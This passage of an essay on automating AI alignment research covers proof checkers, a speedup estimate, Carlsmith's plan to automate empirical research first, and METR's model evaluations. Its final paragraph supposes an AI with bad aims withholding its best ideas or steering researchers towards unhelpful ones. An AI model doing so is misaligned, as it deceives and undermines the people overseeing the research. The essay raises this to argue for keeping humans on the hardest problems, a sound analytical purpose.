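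Wentworth and Lorell's work on natural latents involves both. An AI might extend their theorem to agents whose predictions differ, and a proof checker could confirm the result. Experiments could show whether a trained network contains variables that meet the theorem's conditions. But a proof checker can't establish whether those conditions capture what people mean by sharing a concept, or whether sharing concepts would make an AI much safer.

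Suppose that a theory of agents would take 100 person-years, 40 for proofs and 60 for choosing definitions and judging whether they fit real AI. If AI did all the proofs instantly, the work would still take 60 person-years, which is only about 1.7 times faster. If proofs took 90 of the 100 person-years, automating them would make the work ten times faster. Nobody knows what share of alignment work is proofs. MIRI's doubts about its own mathematical research suggest that finding the right questions may be a large part of the work.

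Carlsmith wants to automate empirical research first and use it to improve how people evaluate conceptual research. For example, researchers could leave recent results in string theory out of an AI's training, then see whether physicists who don't know the subject can get those results from the AI and recognise them as correct. A method that passed this test might help people judge other work they can't evaluate directly. He is cautiously optimistic that building an AI able to do alignment research as well as the best people will not require major conceptual advances that nobody can test. If he is right, AI that developers had aligned by experiment would produce the theory.

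Ordinary science also needs judgement that is hard to check. Suppose one experiment finds that a chemical messenger in the brain is gone within 1 millisecond, and another finds that it takes 10. Other laboratories replicate both results. The first experiment may have measured how fast the chemical leaves the gap between two cells, and the second how long cells take to reabsorb it. Once someone suggests this, an experiment can test it. But if an AI reviews a study and reports no such confusion, that doesn't prove there is none.

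Current AI seems strongest on tasks whose results are easy to check. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The same skills also help developers make AI more capable, so making theory easier to produce doesn't necessarily give alignment researchers more time. Carlsmith observes that a mistake in capabilities research usually results in a failed training run, while a mistake in an argument that a powerful AI is safe might not allow a second attempt.

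An AI with bad aims could also withhold its best ideas or steer researchers towards unhelpful ones. A proof checker would reject its false theorems but accept true ones that had nothing to do with safety. Hubinger strongly supports using AI for alignment research, but he thinks people must keep working on the hardest problems themselves, because otherwise they won't know what to ask for or how to tell whether the AI is doing it well.
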